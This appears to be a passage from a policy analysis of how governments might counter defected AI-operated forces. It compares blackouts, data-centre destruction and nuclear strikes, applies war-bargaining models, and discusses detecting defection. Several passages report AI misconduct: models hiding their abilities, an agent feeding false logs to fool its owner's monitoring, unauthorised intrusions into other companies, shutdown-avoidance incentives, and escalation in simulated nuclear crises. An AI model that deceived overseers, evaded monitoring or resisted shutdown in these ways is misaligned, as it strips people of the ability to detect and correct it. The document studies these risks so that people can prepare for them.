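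Estimates of the death toll in Puerto Rico vary widely. The first official count was 64, and a study commissioned by the island's government later raised it to 2,975. Cowan and colleagues cite a review that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* gives 4,645, and attributes 9.5 percent of those deaths to a lack of electricity for breathing equipment. The 4,645 estimate came from a household survey whose margin of error ran from about 800 to 8,500. All these totals include deaths from the floods and blocked roads as well as the blackout.

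Iraq comes closest to the case of a country at war with an enemy inside it. In early 1991, American-led bombing cut the country's electricity output to about 4 percent of its pre-war level, and water treatment and sewage pumping largely stopped. A survey published in 1992 estimated about 47,000 excess deaths among children under five between January and August 1991. The demographer Beth Daponte estimated that 111,000 people died in 1991 from the war's effects on health, compared with about 3,500 civilians killed directly. But trade sanctions and two failed uprisings also contributed, so nobody can say how many deaths the loss of electricity caused. Later household surveys found no large, lasting rise in Iraqi child mortality in the 1990s. They could have missed a spike of a few months, but they are a reason to treat the 1991 estimates with caution.

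### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

Spain and Puerto Rico both lost roughly ten people per million for each day without power. At that rate, a year-long blackout would kill about 1.2 million of 340 million Americans. A much-repeated claim is that up to 90 percent of Americans, or about 306 million, would die.

The claim goes back to the 2008 hearing. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, described *One Second After*, a novel in which a nuclear pulse destroys the country's infrastructure and 90 percent of the population dies within a year. He asked whether this was realistic. Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He said the country had no experience of losing its infrastructure with a population of 300 million, most of whom could not feed themselves, and that about 30 million could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

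Others then repeated the figure with more authority than Graham had given it. Pry (2014), who had worked for the commission, told a House committee that a pulse "could kill 9 of 10 Americans". James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told the Senate in 2015 that there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90 percent, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly (Power Magazine's *Expert*). Woolsey and Pry also wrote that the commission had "estimated" a toll of up to 90 percent, according to Physics Today's *Could an electric armageddon bring civilization to a cold dark halt*. A critic called the number bogus and said it came from the novel. Pry replied in the Washington Examiner's *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (2017) that this was "completely false", but the proof he quoted was Graham's answer to Bartlett's question about the novel.

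Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, said it estimated that a blackout of more than a year would kill "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", though he added that most Americans would die (The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*). Tens of millions could mean 10 percent of the population, so the commission's members were not all giving the same figure.

Campaigners also use past storms as evidence. Secure the Grid's *Life Without Electricity* (2017) describes how storm blackouts spread to communications, transport, hospitals, food and water, and treats them as an objective basis for judging what an electromagnetic pulse would do. Storms show how one failure leads to another, but the death tolls in measured cases are hundreds of times smaller than the claim requires. Extrapolating from storms to a pulse therefore depends on what happens when no help comes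 and supplies run out.

Graham's argument about a rural economy needs a more careful answer. The United States had about 30 million people around 1860, but its land could have fed more, since settlers were still clearing new farms. However, more than half of American workers farmed then and had the animals and tools to do it by hand, while fewer than 2 percent farm now.

A rough calculation suggests that growing enough food would not be the main problem:

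- The United States harvested about 380 million tonnes of maize in 2024, mostly for animal feed and fuel.
- At 3,600 kilocalories per kilogram, that is about 11,000 kilocalories a day for each of 340 million people.
- If the harvest fell by 48 percent, about 5,700 would remain, more than twice what a person needs.

Most of that grain is in the Midwest, though, and most Americans live elsewhere. Somebody would have to harvest, move and grind it without electricity, and people in the cities would have to survive until it arrived.

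In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) linked the electric grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce in one simulation and checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack severely damaged the American grid and repairs took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough food for everyone if it were shared fairly. If a nuclear electromagnetic pulse hit most of the continental United States and recovery took a year, the result could be famine.

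Very little evidence therefore supports the 90 percent figure, but the fear of mass death in a year-long national blackout is reasonable. The estimate of 1.2 million deaths is probably too low, because Spain had its power back within a day and Puerto Rico received supplies by sea. The toll could conceivably reach tens of millions, depending mostly on how much fuel and transport survived.

### Growing food without industry

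If the blackout covered much of the world, farmers would eventually run out of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed estimates of the effects. It was written mostly by researchers from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that has studied for about a decade how to feed people after global catastrophes.

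Researchers used maps of crop yields around the world to measure how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate. They then reduced the farming inputs to what farmers might have after a global loss of electricity. In their scenario, stocks provide enough diesel for farm machines and about 12 percent of normal fertiliser in the first year, but electric irrigation pumps stop. From the second year, there is no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticide. People slaughter most livestock, and oxen pull the ploughs.

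| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

North America and Oceania lose almost half their yields in the second phase. Africa loses only about a quarter, because many of its farmers now use few industrial inputs. Some regions could lose up to 75 percent.

These figures probably understate the danger. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out improved seed varieties for lack of data, and say this likely makes the predicted losses too small. Their model also reproduced low yields poorly, and low yields are what it has to predict here. It also compares places as they are today, where farmers who have always worked without machines have trained animals, local seed and the right skills, but a farmer in Iowa who lost diesel would have none of these. At the study's assumption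 of one animal per 5 hectares, the American maize crop alone would need about 7 million oxen. The country has more than enough cattle, but almost none that can pull a plough.

The study also assumes that farmers can still get supplies and that some food still reaches consumers, which a war against AI-operated forces could easily prevent.

Earlier work was more hopeful. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concluded that methods without industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter and basic medicine in the short and medium term. Both papers describe what is physically possible if people organise quickly and cooperate. For example, people could replace much of the lost harvest by eating crops that now go to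 animals, but only if the owners of the grain gave or sold it to hungry people.

Some foods can be made without farmland, such as protein grown in tanks from natural gas. They would be little help here because most need working industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could start producing such food before its stocks ran out, but assumes a disaster that leaves infrastructure undamaged.

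A global loss of industry could kill a large part of humanity, mostly in countries that now depend on machines or imported food. Extinction from this cause alone looks very unlikely, since crop yields in most of the world would still be more than half of today's. The collapse could be permanent if the AI-operated forces controlled the mines, factories and remaining fuel that survivors would need to rebuild.

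### Losing data centres and the internet

Destroying data centres would kill few people directly if the staff got out first. Most of the harm would come from losing the services that run there. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took down more than 600 public systems, including post-office banking and mobile identity cards. It also destroyed a shared drive of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. Officials were still restoring systems weeks later.

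Payments fail quickly when communications networks go down. In July 2022 a faulty network update at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off about 12 million customers for roughly a day. Debit payments stopped working across the country, and some callers could not reach the emergency services. People can use cash instead, but many carry little, and cash machines need a connection too.

Computer failures do more serious harm in hospitals. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. A month earlier, criminals attacked the computers of a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospitals later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

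Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants usually keep the computers that control their pumps and valves on site, so they can run for a while without a distant data centre. But their owners may still shut them down. In May 2021 hackers attacked the business computers of the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company closed the pipeline for five days, even though the attack had not reached the pipeline's controls. Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for about five weeks after a cyberattack in 2025.

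None of these failures came close to causing mass death, but they were short or affected only some organisations, and almost everyone involved could still phone a supplier or buy food somewhere else. Nobody has measured what happens when a modern country loses most of its data centres for months. Vermeer expects a global internet shutdown to severely disrupt essential services. *AI Takeover Failsafes* classes destroying data centres and cutting internet cables as severe infrastructure damage, with years of rebuilding. It ranks a worldwide grid shutdown as worse and electromagnetic pulses as worst of all, but these rankings are one writer's judgement.

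For now, losing data centres looks severely disruptive, and it could kill people if food distribution or hospital supplies broke down for weeks. If the phones still worked, most rich countries could probably prevent that by going back to phone calls and paper.

### Nuclear strikes on the ground

A nuclear weapon kills through blast, heat and radiation. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945, small by modern standards, killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year. A strike on an isolated base would kill far fewer immediately, but an explosion at or near the ground throws up radioactive dust that can be deadly far downwind. Many data centres are near cities, where a strike could kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb or more.

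The global danger is that soot from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled this in a 2022 study in *Nature Food*.

| Weapons used on cities and industry | Soot | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
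| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The estimates assume that countries stop trading food. ALLFED's *Catastrophic Risks to Food* says that a nuclear war could cut world food production by up to about 90 percent, which is consistent with the worst of these cases.

Other scientists expect much less cooling. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated an exchange of 100 small nuclear weapons between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to affect the climate for long. The amount of cooling depends on how much there is to burn, how hot the fires get and how high the smoke rises, and nobody can test this at full scale.

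People attacking a defected army with nuclear weapons would presumably aim at bases and computers, which hold much less fuel for a fire than a city does. A handful of such strikes would probably produce too little soot to change the world's climate. The greater risk is that another nuclear power would misread the strikes and respond, or that the AI side would fire its own weapons.

Even under the highest estimate, more than a billion people would live, so extinction would require something more, such as machines that kept killing survivors.

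### Why help from outside matters so much

Puerto Rico's dialysis centres brought in generators, water filters and medical supplies from the American mainland. After a storm in August 2020, parts of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had no power for about two weeks (Union of Concerned Scientists' *The 10 Worst Power Outages in the Central United States Since 2020*). Nobody starved, because the rest of the country was still working and could send crews and food.

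*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a severe local failure does not automatically become a global catastrophe, because spare capacity, other suppliers and emergency institutions can contain it. A larger disaster uses up those defences. For example, if each person needs a kilogram of food a day, a region of 10 million needs 10,000 tonnes a day, or 500 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each, which neighbouring regions could send. A country of 340 million would need 17,000 lorries a day from abroad, and nobody could send any if the whole world had lost its electricity.

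Repairs would also be harder after a larger blackout. A region can borrow transformers and engineers, but a country that lost hundreds of large transformers would have to wait for foreign factories, and after a global pulse many of those factories would have no power either. A blackout affecting ten times as many people could therefore kill far more than ten times as many.

Making an act reversible also limits the harm. A grid operator that disconnects a region can reconnect it that evening if hospitals begin to fail, and officials can undo the order if they were wrong about what the machines were doing. Neither is possible once a government has burnt out its transformers. Regional, reversible acts can still kill hundreds or thousands of people, but a mistake would be limited in size and people elsewhere could correct it, which would not be true of a global, irreversible act.

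### Growing dependence on AI

Most estimates of this harm come from societies that could still run without AI, but future societies may not be able to. Jackson notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that AI agents might replace human workers as well as assist them, and argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

In an invented example, a food distributor has 100 planners who each direct 20 lorries, and it replaces 90 of them with an AI system. If somebody then destroys the data centre that runs the system, the ten remaining planners can direct only 200 of the 2,000 lorries, although every lorry still has a driver and fuel. Destroying the data centre before automation would have done the company very little harm.

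If a country automated its hospitals, farms and waterworks in this way, destroying its data centres could become almost as deadly as a blackout. Cutting communications would stop tractors and ambulances that need remote instructions. People would find it harder to live without electricity, because fewer of them would know how to run anything by hand. A labour boycott would also become riskier, since the AI side could respond by withdrawing services the strikers needed to live. Human soldiers would depend on the same failing hospitals and food deliveries.

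Dependence also reduces how long people can hold out, and robots let the machines run for longer. A blackout that people could outlast in 2026 might defeat them ten years later, even with the same stocks of food and fuel.

### The options compared

In the table, M marks an entry based on a measured event, E marks an estimate from a model, and C marks conjecture. None of the measured events involved a defected army, which could attack repair crews and aid convoys, so actual tolls could be higher. The death figures exclude anyone the AI-operated forces would kill anyway.

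| Option | Area affected | Duration | Likely deaths | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting one data centre | One site and its customers (M) | As long as people choose (C) | Few or none (C) | Yes, within hours (C) |
| Destroying most of a country's data centres | One country, with effects abroad (C) | Months to years (M for single sites) | Tens to thousands (C) | Partly; data without backups is lost (M) |
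| National internet shutdown | One country (M) | Days to weeks (M) | Few at first, rising with time (C) | Yes, quickly (M) |
| Short regional blackout | A region or country (M) | Hours to days (M) | Hundreds (M); over 10,000 in one city in extreme heat (E) | Yes, if equipment survives (M) |
| Regional grid destruction | A region (M) | Months (M) | About 0.1 percent of residents with outside help (M); more without it (C) | Yes, slowly (M) |
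| One nuclear pulse | Several states or more (E) | Days to a year or longer (C) | Hundreds to millions (C) | Partly (C) |
| Several pulses over one large country | Most of the country (E) | A year or longer (C) | Millions to tens of millions (C) | Slowly, with foreign help (C) |
| Global loss of electricity and industry | The world (C) | Years (C) | Possibly billions (C); staple crop yields down 35 to 48 percent (E) | Perhaps never (C) |
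| Refusing military work only | Selected workplaces (C) | Months (C) | Few, apart from reprisals (C) | Yes (C) |
| Fighting with older weapons | Battle zones (M) | Weeks to years (M) | Thousands to millions (M for past wars) | The fighting can stop (M) |
| A few nuclear strikes on the ground | Target areas and land downwind (M) | Days to decades (M) | Thousands to hundreds of thousands (C) | No (M) |
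| Nuclear war between major powers | The world (E) | Years of cooling (E) | Hundreds of millions to more than 5 billion (E) | No (C) |

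## Threatening destruction instead of carrying it out

Threatening destruction may be useful even when carrying it out would be ruinous, because the AI side might give something up to avoid it. Nuclear-armed states have relied on such threats since the Cold War, despite having strong reasons not to carry them out. After a defection, a government might threaten to cut power to the region around a hostile data centre unless the AI-operated forces stayed out of the cities. But those forces could make threats too, and people would lose more than the AI side from most kinds of destruction.

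### War as a failed bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so two sides that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they often fail to do so. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because they would have no reason to bargain with humans. A newly defected army that still needs fuel and repairs is fairly close to the systems he does consider.

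Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as territory, electricity, computing and control of the government. The AI side would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. War would also cost the AI side c_A and the humans c_H, as shares of what is at stake. (Goldstein uses one shared loss. Fearon's separate costs suit this case better, because a blackout may hurt one side far more than the other.)

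- The AI side expects p − c_A from war.
- The humans expect 1 − p − c_H.
- Any split that gives the AI side between p − c_A and p + c_H is better than war for both.

If p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_H = 0.3, the AI side expects 0.5 from war and the humans expect 0.1. Both would prefer to war any deal that gives the AI side between 0.5 and 0.9. Which of these deals they reach depends on how well each side bargains. The last column of the table assumes both gain equally from avoiding war.

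| Case | c_A | c_H | AI side's share in a possible deal | Humans' share if both gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Humans can do more damage to the AI side alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| War becomes worse for humans alone | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 |
| War becomes worse for both by the same amount | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.3 |

A credible threat therefore helps people only if it adds more to the AI side's costs than to their own. This resembles the test of relative harm, except that costs here include everything each side cares about, such as civilian deaths, as well as its ability to fight. A threat can also work by changing the odds. If people could cut p from 0.6 to 0.5, for instance by disconnecting data centres, they would gain as much as by raising c_A by 0.2.

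Fearon's c_A measures a side's expected losses from war relative to how much it values winning. An AI side that valued winning very highly would have a small c_A even if it expected to lose most of its machines.

### How much leverage people need

A deal can be better for people than war and still leave them badly off. If the AI side got 0.9 of what was in dispute, people would keep a tenth. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when a bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about them, their leverage comes from the output it would lose without their cooperation and the damage they could do if talks failed. Together, these have to exceed the share of resources that people need to live as well as before.

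In an invented example, people need 20% of all resources. The AI would lose 15% of its output without human workers, and people could destroy another 10%. This gives people leverage of 25%, so a deal acceptable to both sides is possible. If robots took over most of the work and the AI would lose only 5% without human workers, people's leverage would fall to 15%, and the AI would not accept any deal that gave them enough.

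The damage people can do also matters less as the AI side grows. If its output rises tenfold while people can destroy only as much as before, the 0.10 becomes 0.01. Mohseni assumes this trend without proving it, but it is plausible for a force that controls its own factories. Mohseni therefore advises people to preserve their ability to inflict losses, which would be their only remaining leverage once AI no longer needed them.

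### Hidden strength

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of victory at 0.8, the humans put the AI side's chance at 0.3, and each side's losses from war are the same as in the starting case. The AI side won't accept a share below 0.7, and the humans won't concede more than 0.6, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever each side is more optimistic about its own chances than the other side is, and their estimates differ by more than the total losses from war, here 0.4.

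Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between people and AI systems. The two have never fought, and nobody can work out an AI system's chance of winning a war from its test scores. Many people may also refuse to believe that a machine they own could be an opponent. A government would at least know which vehicles and weapons it had bought for an army that defected, but not what the army planned to do with them. In Mohseni's model, even well-aligned AI systems may hide their abilities if they expect people to halt any powerful system, so people might underestimate them at first.

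Each side also has reasons to leave the other unsure of its strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it struck at once. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the Russians because they would not have believed a boast, and explaining its war plan could have ruined it.

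For the same reason, options that depend on surprise would make poor threats against a defected army. If people proved that they could still cut the power to a data centre, they would show the AI side what to seize or guard.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight because neither trusts the other to keep a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares war to a costly lottery. Both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds instead of fighting, but nobody could make the loser accept the result. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that even agents with incompatible goals should prefer the right lottery to a costly fight, unless one of them values the other's losses for their own sake.

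Some concessions also make the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Goldstein sees the same problem with an off-switch, since an AI side that accepted one would be less able to enforce the rest of the deal. A government that withdrew its staff from power stations in exchange for peace would weaken itself in the same way.

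A large advantage for whoever attacks first can make any deal unstable. Suppose the AI side would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first, but only 0.4 if people did. With the starting costs, the AI side would attack unless it got a share of at least 0.75, and people would attack if they had to give up more than 0.7. No split satisfies both, although both would prefer peace to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise.

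Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common, and notes that leaders did not reason this way even in 1914. But AI-operated forces could hit many targets within hours, and people might be able to reach some data centres only while those sites were unguarded. Both conditions would make striking first more valuable than it was in 1914.

### Why people might strike early

Suppose everyone expects p to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 as the AI side builds more machines. War now is worth 0.1 to the humans. War later would be worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.2, which is worse than surrendering everything. If the two sides still split the gains from avoiding war equally, the AI side would then take the whole prize and leave the humans with nothing, so they would do better to fight now.

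Fearon explains that a side losing power may start a war because it fears the peace it will have to accept. People in this position might therefore start one even if they don't expect to be attacked later.

But war is not inevitable on these numbers. Even at p = 0.9, the AI side expects only 0.8 from fighting, so it could leave people as much as 0.2 and still prefer peace. If people trusted it to leave them more than 0.1, they would have no reason to strike early. Powell shows that no promise can work once the shift in power exceeds the total cost of war. Here the shift is 0.3 and the cost is 0.4, so a workable promise is not ruled out.

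Ways of fighting that are less harmful to people would remove that margin. If people found an option that reduced c_H to 0.1, war now would be worth 0.3 to them, while the most they could get later would still be 0.2. They would strike even if they trusted the AI side completely. Such an option would therefore help people in a fight, but it would also make starting one early more tempting.

Power can also shift toward humans, because a defected army that cannot make its own spare parts grows weaker during a boycott. The AI side would then have a reason to attack before its stocks ran down, so a successful threat to withhold supplies might bring on the war it was supposed to prevent.

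Saklakov (2026) analyzes the AI's incentives in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. If an AI loses nothing by fighting, there is no stable peace, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first. In one example, the AI earns one unit per period, values each period 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 units. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in the fight, so it will fight unless it would lose more than about 49.

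The same formulas show why a threat must come with a promise not to shut the AI down if it cooperates. If the AI were certain that people would never shut it down, cooperation would be worth 100 units and it would have no reason to fight, even if it lost nothing by fighting. A threat to destroy it whatever it does gives it a reason to fight. The model overstates the AI's incentive to fight because it assumes that every takeover succeeds. Still, a government facing a defected army would find it very hard to make that promise credible, because everyone would expect it to delete those AI systems as soon as it safely could.

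### Hostage threats by the AI side

Shulman told Patel that an AI able to kill most people, for example with biological weapons, would deal with governments much as a nuclear power does. Leaders who had planned to destroy its servers might hesitate if most of their citizens would die in return.

Patel objected that a government should accept even terrible losses rather than lose control for good. Shulman replied that its leaders would be comparing certain death now with an offer of good treatment that might be honest. He did not think such a threat alone could win the AI control of the world, but it could hold off many countermeasures while the AI built infrastructure that could survive without humans. In the bargaining model, p would keep rising during that time.

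A defected army might not need a new weapon to threaten cities with destruction. It could already have drones around them or control of their water and electricity. It could spare towns that surrendered and attack those that resisted, so that each town had a reason to give in before its neighbours did.

People would find it difficult to answer an AI system's threat of destruction with a similar threat. Goldstein argues that states at war often respect limits because each side can retaliate in kind. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, which would leave people with nothing comparable to threaten.

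He revives an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, a "price list" that would state in advance what the attacker would lose for each attack. It might pair every human city with a cluster of computers to be destroyed if the city were attacked. The idea suits a defected army better than a program spread across the internet, because an army also has bases, factories and vehicles that could go on the list. But the AI side would learn from the list what to protect or move. The threat also works only while the targets are intact, so a government that bombed every data centre in the first week would have little left to threaten.

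### Whether mutual destruction would deter AI systems

Shulman doubts that the fear of mutual destruction would restrain AI systems as it restrains people. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so the goals that result probably don't include keeping any one copy running. If some copies survived, along with a hidden facility from which to rebuild, the AI side might accept a war that destroyed everything else.

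AI systems might be more cautious because, as Shulman points out, they could be divided. A faction that started a mutually destructive war would suffer for it, while the factions that stayed out would gain. People might then deter one group by making clear that its rivals would take whatever it lost.

The AIs might also value continuity. Saklakov builds on earlier proofs that, in a broad class of models, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. This is compatible with Shulman's point, because an AI could be indifferent to losing 1,000 copies and still go to great lengths to save the last one, or the computers and factories its plans required. A threat would have to endanger those plans, which destroying copies might not do.

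For now, the best reason to expect restraint is probably that the AI side needs human industry. But its existing chips would last for years, so losing the chip factories might not deter an AI that cared only about winning a war within months.

### How language models have responded to threats

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models announced an intention and separately chose an action, so they could bluff. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model made a concession or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, although some reduced their level of violence. When both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats, the conflict sped up.

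Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit. Payne describes a model that seemed passive until it faced defeat by a deadline, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. This is a worrying result for any plan to give a defected army an ultimatum with a deadline, since the deadline itself could lead the army to escalate.

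The models were playing human leaders, though, not protecting themselves, and newer models may behave differently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for one model to 23 percent for another. All five answers were the same for only 43 percent of those questions.

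So Payne's results do not reveal a fixed disposition that every AI shares. The inconsistency is also a problem for people making threats, because they could not be confident how a model would react even if they had tested a copy of it. Copies of one model might also react differently from one another, which could split the AI side or leave some units fighting after others had agreed to stop.

### Making a costly threat believable

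In the starting case, war is worth 0.1 to the humans. If the AI side offers them 0.05, their threat to fight is credible because they would do better by fighting. If it offers 0.15, carrying out the threat would leave them worse off, and the AI side can work this out. It could therefore offer slightly more than 0.1 and ignore any threat to cause blackouts.

People could make smaller threats instead. Disconnecting one data centre harms few people, so a government could do it, wait for a response and then disconnect another. Each success would show that the government was still able and willing to act. But the AI side would also learn from each one and guard the remaining sites better, so the government could probably repeat this only a few times.

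A bigger threat needs some way to stop the people making it from backing down. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which add a penalty for breaking one's word, from "hard" ones, which remove the choice, as an army does when it burns its boats. A government could give grid operators a standing order to cut power to the AI side's sites if they lost contact with the government, much as British submarine captains carry instructions in case their government is destroyed. The order would deter the AI side only if the AI side knew about it. But the AI side could then try to forge the daily message that kept the operators from acting, and a telephone fault that blocked the real message could cause a blackout nobody wanted.

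Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because less is left to human control. But after AI-operated forces had stopped obeying, people could hardly trust another automated system with their last threat.

People could also threaten to risk a disaster rather than to cause one for certain. Suppose they would lose 0.4 from a national blackout. Few would believe a government that threatened to cause one, but it might plausibly take a step with a 10 percent chance of causing one, for an expected loss of 0.04. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of the theory of deterrence, called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The risk accumulates, so after five such steps the chance that the blackout has happened is about 41 percent. An AI side that was better at judging the odds, or less afraid of the outcome,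 could keep going until people stopped.

Reputation sometimes makes it rational to carry out a threat even when doing so brings the threatener more immediate harm than good. Fearon suggests that small nations such as Finland may fight much larger ones partly to show that they are hard to subjugate. A government in its last war would gain little from such a reputation, but its allies might want other AI systems to see that a rebellion had brought the rebels heavy losses. The allies could promise to complete the threatened destruction themselves, and they would suffer less of the damage.

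The AI side could also try to remove a threat by killing or frightening the official in charge of it. Several people in different places would therefore need the authority to carry out the threat, but each would raise the chance of someone doing so by mistake.

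## Recognising defection in time, and preparing beforehand

Threats and attacks depend on someone in authority realising that a defection has happened. The first signs would probably be confusing. A few drones might ignore an order to return, a patrol robot might shoot the wrong people, or a command screen might show units in the wrong place. A software fault, a hacker or a foreign enemy could cause any of these, and officials would lose time working out the cause. They would also have to weigh the known, immediate harm of a shutdown against a danger they could only guess at.

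### Why the first signs would be ambiguous

A weapon firing without a human order is weak evidence that it has defected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Patriot air-defence batteries and several other systems have for decades been able to choose and attack targets without anyone pulling a trigger for each shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and nobody had reason to suspect a rebellion. Jackson expects AI failures to become routine, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which the parts of a complicated system affect each other so quickly that operators struggle even to understand an error.

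The more often machines fail for ordinary reasons, the harder it is to spot a defection. In an invented example, an army has 1,000 unexplained AI failures a year and a 1 percent chance of a defection. One warning sign, a unit that ignores a recall order, appears in 90 percent of defections and 2 percent of ordinary failures. Commanders would therefore see about 20 false alarms a year. They could then look for a second sign, such as hidden messages between units, which appears in 90 percent of defections but only 1 percent of those false alarms.

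| What commanders see | Chance that it is a defection |
|---|---|
| The first sign | 0.045% (1 in 2,200) |
| Both signs | 3.9% (1 in 26) |
| Both signs, when the AI side can hide the second in nine of ten defections | 0.45% (1 in 220) |

If a missed defection would do 100 times as much damage as a needless shutdown, a shutdown makes sense once the chance of defection exceeds 1 percent. The first sign alone leaves the chance far below that, while both signs together raise it above 1 percent. But if the AI side can usually hide the second sign, commanders would rarely see both, and the chance would be below 1 percent even when they did.

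AI systems that reported on a force's condition would be well placed to hide signs of defection. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine an AI agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while sending its owner false logs, so the owner's monitoring shows nothing wrong. An army could guard against this by sending people to count vehicles and compare the counts with the computer records, but that takes time and staff.

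Even AI companies can be slow to notice much simpler incidents. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu, describes how OpenAI models hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed its own tests only after this became known, and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

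### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might react to an attack whose source they don't know. For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran the same two-hour exercise with four different groups, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

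In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they did not communicate with anyone.

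The advice depended heavily on whom the participants suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks |

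The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could have ruined the best response. Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever it was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, protecting military communications, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

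Participants were much less sure how to carry any of this out. In every run, they questioned whether the government could shut down vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale, and they did not know which were most vulnerable. The government would have depended on the owners of infected networks for information about what the AI was doing. All four groups proposed responses that required close coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one is recorded as pointing out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate.

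Participants wanted the government to have three capabilities before such a crisis:

1. A way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, probably with help from AI companies.
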